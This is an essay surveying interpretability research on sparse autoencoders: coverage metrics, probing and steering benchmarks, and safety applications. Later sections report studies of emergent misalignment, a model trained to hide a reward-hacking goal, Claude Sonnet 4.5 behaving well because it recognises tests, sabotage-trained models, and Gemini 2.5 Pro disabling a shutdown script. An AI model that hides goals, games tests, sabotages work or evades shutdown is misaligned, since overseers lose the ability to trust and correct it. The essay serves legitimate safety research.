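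Cammarata argues in an essay that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). But Templeton and colleagues found that most of the features they sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet had no close match among the neurons in earlier layers. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream, however, which may store information differently from the neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where saving space matters much more, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while SAEs remain useful for the residual stream.

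The texts that researchers choose matter as well. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. Researchers may learn little about such behaviour from results on familiar text. The proposed tests instead use gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, attempts to break a model's safety training, and the instructions that developers write for it. Another proposed test is to invent a random process, show the model a list of observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model then has to learn the pattern from the prompt, so neurons that store facts from training would not be enough.

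The post also proposes a useful minimum standard for explanations. They should let us predict more about the model's behaviour than we could from the prompt alone. If a user asks about the *Titanic*, anyone can guess that the reply will mention a ship. A description of the *Titanic* neuron helps only if it lets us predict something less obvious.

Nanda's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term programme to understand networks fully to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. For that research, being able to explain the particular neurons involved in an incident matters more than the share of all neurons that have a clear function.

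### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

Researchers who use SAEs have their own measures of coverage. The most direct is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE rebuilds:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the score was at least 0.65.

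The share of activation variance that an SAE explains can far overstate or understate how much of the model's behaviour it explains. Suppose activations vary in two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and only the second direction affects later layers. An SAE that reconstructs only the first direction explains 99 percent of the variance but none of the behaviour, while one that reconstructs only the second explains 1 percent of the variance and all of the behaviour.

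To avoid this problem, researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's version while the model runs, and measure the average loss over many tokens of real text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. An average loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent.

They often convert the result into "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero:

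loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero wrecks the model, so the resulting loss, L_zero, is very high and almost any replacement does well by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, prefers to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. By that estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model usually made it perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 SAE, broadly agreed in a reply and wrote that comparisons with zero give misleadingly large numbers.

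An invented model shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose its loss is 2.0, that zeroing the activations raises this to 10, and that training a similar model with a fraction C of the computing power gives a loss of:

L = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

The exponent and the lower limit of 1.7 are close to those in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of how loss depends on training.

| Loss with the SAE | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
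|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0% | 100% | All of it |
| 2.12 | 6% | 98% | A tenth |
| 2.30 | 15% | 96% | A hundredth |
| 2.55 | 27% | 93% | A thousandth |

An SAE that recovers 96 percent of the loss leaves the model performing only as well as one trained with 1 percent of the compute. This is because a model learns the easiest patterns, such as common words and basic grammar, very early. Those patterns account for most of the fall in loss from 10 to 2, and later improvements are small and take far more compute. For the same reason, Bushnaq considers a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

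On this curve, the 2.9 percent rise that Tigges and colleagues call modest would be equivalent to losing more than two thirds of the training compute. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B will have a different curve, so this isn't an estimate for that model, but it shows why we need a scale, such as training compute, to judge how much a small percentage matters.

Lost compute also has weaknesses as a measure. Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the right curve is usually hard to find, and preferred to report the plain change in loss. A model that performs as if it had a tenth of the training may not have lost nine tenths of its features, because slight errors in all of them could have the same effect. Bushnaq's estimate was for an SAE at a single layer, but a circuit of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers, which could increase the loss.

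All of these measures average over ordinary text, so rare skills hardly affect them, though safety researchers may care most about such skills. If an SAE breaks a skill that matters on one token in 100,000, and raises the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

### How 90 percent can become less than 0.01 percent

The same set of descriptions can give almost any coverage figure, depending on how much of a behaviour people want to explain. Suppose that 90 percent of a model's neurons have correct descriptions, and that each reply depends on 100 neurons chosen at random. On average, we can describe 90 of the neurons behind a reply, but the chance that we can describe all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. Coverage is therefore 90 percent if we count neurons, but less than 0.01 percent if we count completely described replies. Hilton may have had something else in mind,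 but the two figures don't have to conflict.

Requiring an explanation of all 100 neurons is too strict for most purposes. If the ten unexplained neurons each have a slight effect, we may understand the reply quite well without them. But if one of them determines whether the model refuses a request, describing the other 90 won't explain the refusal.

Researchers could get a more informative figure by extending Goodfire's simulations to every neuron at once. They would run the model on activations predicted only from the written descriptions, measure the loss, and estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss. If the loss matched that of a much weaker model, it would show that the descriptions leave out a lot, even if 90 percent of them are correct. Researchers could then repeat the test on the unusual prompts that testingthewaters lists, where a gap in the descriptions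 is more likely to matter.

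## Whether feature catalogues help with practical tasks

We can judge a feature catalogue by how much it helps with practical tasks, without measuring its coverage. If it captures the concepts a model uses, it should help people do at least one task better than simpler tools do.

A Google DeepMind team adopted this test after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) explains why. SAEs can't be checked against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. But if SAEs will one day help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with something easier. The team therefore chose a task people cared about for other reasons and compared SAEs with well-made versions of the standard methods.

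### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to recognise when someone asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around the model's safety training. The standard method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights so that harmful requests get high scores. An SAE probe works the same way, but each x is a feature's activation, and the probe usually reads only a few features. The team expected the small number of features to help with unfamiliar requests. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental quirks of its training examples, while a probe that reads a few features for danger or violence has fewer weights to fit to those quirks.

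Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous instruction and asked for synonyms of its words. The linear probe was almost perfect on the new examples. The best single feature did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chatbot conversations. Probes that used five or more features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar kinds of request but got worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

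There are at least two possible reasons. The SAE may have missed the model's concept of harmful intent, in which case a larger or better dictionary might include it. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may succeed by combining many other concepts. In that case the SAE could be working properly, and adding entries to its dictionary wouldn't help.

Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed that the experiment tests the quality of features. Marks expects that even a perfect catalogue might not produce probes that generalise much better, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. The DeepMind team had also become less sure that it would. The result is therefore better evidence about whether SAEs are useful for this task than about whether their features are real.

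### More than a hundred classification tasks

One task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

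With so many methods and tasks, some SAE probe was bound to score best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task using one set of data and scored it on another. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added to the options. When training data was plentiful, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly worse than with the ordinary methods alone.

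They then tried harder conditions, where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. Some probes had as few as two training examples, some had very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and some had wrong labels on up to half their training data. On eight tasks, the test examples differed from the training examples in language, style or difficulty. On average, the SAE probes had no advantage in any of these conditions.

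An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison could produce such an advantage. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of a text, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of datasets. Letting only the SAE probes read every token raised this to 19.6 percent. When the ordinary probes could read every token too, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

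The study also compared SAEs with between about 16,000 and 1 million features. Catalogue length made little difference to how well the probes worked on these tasks. Allowing more features to be active at once helped more.

A feature can be narrower than its label suggests. For example, one feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

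A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objects to the researchers' use of the same layer for every task. If a model represents a concept with a few features only at another layer, this choice would hurt an SAE probe more than an ordinary one. Goodfire argues that most evaluations may underestimate SAEs in real use because they have used clean labels and familiar data, and offers detecting personal information as its own example. DeepMind's team accepts this as an interesting counterexample, but notes that the SAE still lost when all the data was in English.

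### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published feature labels, so each one had an entry in the Gemma Scope catalogue.

A language model gave each steered reply a score from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the user's instruction (*i*) and reading fluently (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

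score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and any score of 0 makes the total 0. A model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when someone asks for a soup recipe would therefore score 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
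| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to find a direction. Researchers average the activations on texts that contain a concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. This method needed only 144 examples per concept and beat the SAE features on both tasks.

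The two SAE rows suggest that the labels caused much of the problem with detection. Choosing a feature with the help of examples, rather than by its label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but choosing by label picked a different feature. Wu and colleagues also suspect the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The right feature could be even harder to find in a larger catalogue with labels of the same quality.

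However, better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be a poor way to produce it. Prompting steered much better than the other methods, which is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow prompts.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

In all these tests, the researchers started with a concept and used a method to detect or produce it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are least useful for this kind of task, because someone who already knows the concept can collect examples of it or put it in a prompt. SAEs should be more useful for finding which concept matters when there are too many to list by hand.

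The main example is explaining why some news headlines get more clicks than others. Researchers train an SAE on a model's representations of the headlines, pick out the features that predict clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful.

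Unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. Once the label has suggested protests, researchers can discard the feature and mark for themselves which headlines mention protests. Their count will be right even if the feature missed half of those headlines, whereas a detector built on the feature would keep missing half.

Discovery is the best practical case for a large catalogue, because it can succeed only if the catalogue contains the answer. Narrow entries can also settle questions that broad ones can't. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" because the transcoder had a feature for rabbits. Peng and colleagues point out that a feature for animals in general would not have identified the word.

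The studies with negative results also produced discoveries. When the DeepMind team looked for features that separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the best responded to question marks. The team found that only the harmless examples contained questions, and removed this and similar differences before training the probes. This probably helped the linear probe as well, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

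Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE feature for ungrammatical text did not always match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, often because the labels were wrong. They used another feature to find that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. The SAE made these faults easy to notice, but both could also be found with a simpler method, by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

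The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the results, though Peng and colleagues drew it after many of those results were already available. The researchers also acknowledge exceptions, including later evidence that SAE features can steer models well if the right ones are selected.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o further on insecure code made it malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health and law. One model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they describe how they looked for the cause:

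1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, and compared the average activations of 2.1 million SAE features.
2. They selected 1,000 features whose activations had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, and kept the ten that had the most control over misaligned behaviour.
4. They studied the texts that activated those ten.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features were connected with sarcasm. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give dangerous car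 advice, so training on such advice would make the model more likely to imitate a villain in other conversations too.

The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

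Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy search. They already knew what behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They also tried the first step with only the training examples, as if nobody had noticed the misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. Someone could read 100 labels in an hour or two, so the method might have alerted researchers to the misalignment, although testing the features' effects would still have required some idea of what to test for.

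Later evidence suggests that the finding doesn't depend on one model or one SAE. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. Training on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use in jailbreaks, and weakened features connected with safety and being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

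OpenAI needed a catalogue large enough to include the relevant features, but only ten of its roughly 2 million features mattered. OpenAI found those ten mainly by comparing the two models, without having to label the rest. The simplest fix, training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, almost eliminated the problem without using the catalogue.

### Looking for hidden goals before release

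An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals its developers didn't intend. To practise such audits, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and in 2025 asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three teams identified the objective, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data.

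The three successes cannot all be credited to SAEs. The winning teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model messages. Marks, who helped run the game, later accepted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. DeepMind's team points out that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. A real model might have a hidden goal that did not come from such documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now run their own comparisons.

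Interpretability has also helped audit a commercial model. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAE features did no better than this ordinary steering direction.

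In 2026 Anthropic began testing whether its audits would expose a model that was trying to sabotage the company. It trained three models to do things like delete data and break code, mainly when Anthropic's own staff were using them, and ran another blind auditing game with them. It didn't train the models to hide their attempts or evade the auditors, so they are easier to catch than a model that tries to avoid detection.

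### Use without understanding, and the reverse

The Sonnet 4.5 audit was useful, but it didn't explain how the model recognises a test. It also left some doubt about whether the direction represented only awareness of tests. If the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused some of the bad behaviour. DeepMind's team considers this unlikely but thinks researchers should check for it.

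The question-mark feature helped fix a dataset, but it didn't explain anything the model does with questions. The toxic persona feature comes closer to an explanation, because it connects bad car advice with bank robbery. But Wang and colleagues say they understand little about how these features interact to produce particular behaviour, and that circuits might be needed to find out.

An explanation can also be correct and have no present use. Knowing how Claude adds 36 and 59 doesn't help anyone do sums, since a calculator is faster and more reliable. That explanation would score nothing on a practical test, while a steering direction that worked would get full marks even if nobody knew why it worked. If a catalogue does worse than a simple probe at some task, that is good evidence that the catalogue isn't worth building for that task, but weaker evidence that its entries are wrong.

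### Whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation

DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority in March 2025, some months before it announced that it was turning away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision* recommends that researchers choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and measure whether they succeed. The team regrets spending so long improving reconstruction error and sparsity, because it couldn't say what a better score would allow anyone to do.

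One of its examples needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems first. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The team still values SAEs for discovery and doesn't object to others pursuing more ambitious goals. The introduction to Wiblin's July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, describes a more modest hope of picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and relying on other methods for the rest. An incomplete catalogue would be acceptable on that view.

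In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They argue that if a paragraph could explain what terabytes of weights do, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation, they say, has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. In one example, researchers spent months finding a group of parts in DeepMind's Chinchilla model that were involved in one task, but those parts explained the model's behavior less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

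Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which finds directions for broad traits such as honesty and uses them to control the model. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports this advice, but it also weakens their claim that interpretability has produced almost no returns, at least if the field includes work with such directions. In *AXBENCH*, difference in means, a method of the kind they favour, beat SAE features at steering but did much worse than prompting.

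Their argument about compression is a strong one against a complete explanation that one person could read. It applies less to catalogues, which can be as long as they need to be if people or AI agents look up only the relevant parts. The difficulty is finding those parts, and the before-and-after comparison of GPT-4o is one way to do this.

Those who still aim at full understanding say it is too early to give up. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. It argues that biologists have made great progress with far less access to what they study. It also compares interpretability tools to the microscope, whose greatest benefits came from the biology it made possible. Some benefits of genetic discoveries also took decades to reach medicine, though experiments on networks are much faster.

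*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to requiring researchers to beat simple methods on every task, because the work that survives will be whatever improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on DeepMind's essay similarly asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly, as when researchers use an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. That seems a fair answer, but such a prediction doesn't have to be useful for anything else.

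Marks takes a position between the two sides. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete versions should be useful already. He expects most of the value to come from cases where nobody can collect the examples that a probe needs. For instance, a model might tell people what it believes, or what it thinks they believe. These answers differ only when the model thinks people are wrong, and people may not know when they are wrong, which makes it hard to collect examples that distinguish the two.

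Marks and colleagues tried a simpler case of this problem, with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They read the labels of its features and removed those related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, although the task had seemed to require a catalogue. Marks still thinks the approach could succeed where there are no such words to delete. Another participant in the discussion doubts that such cases will arise if people put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability.
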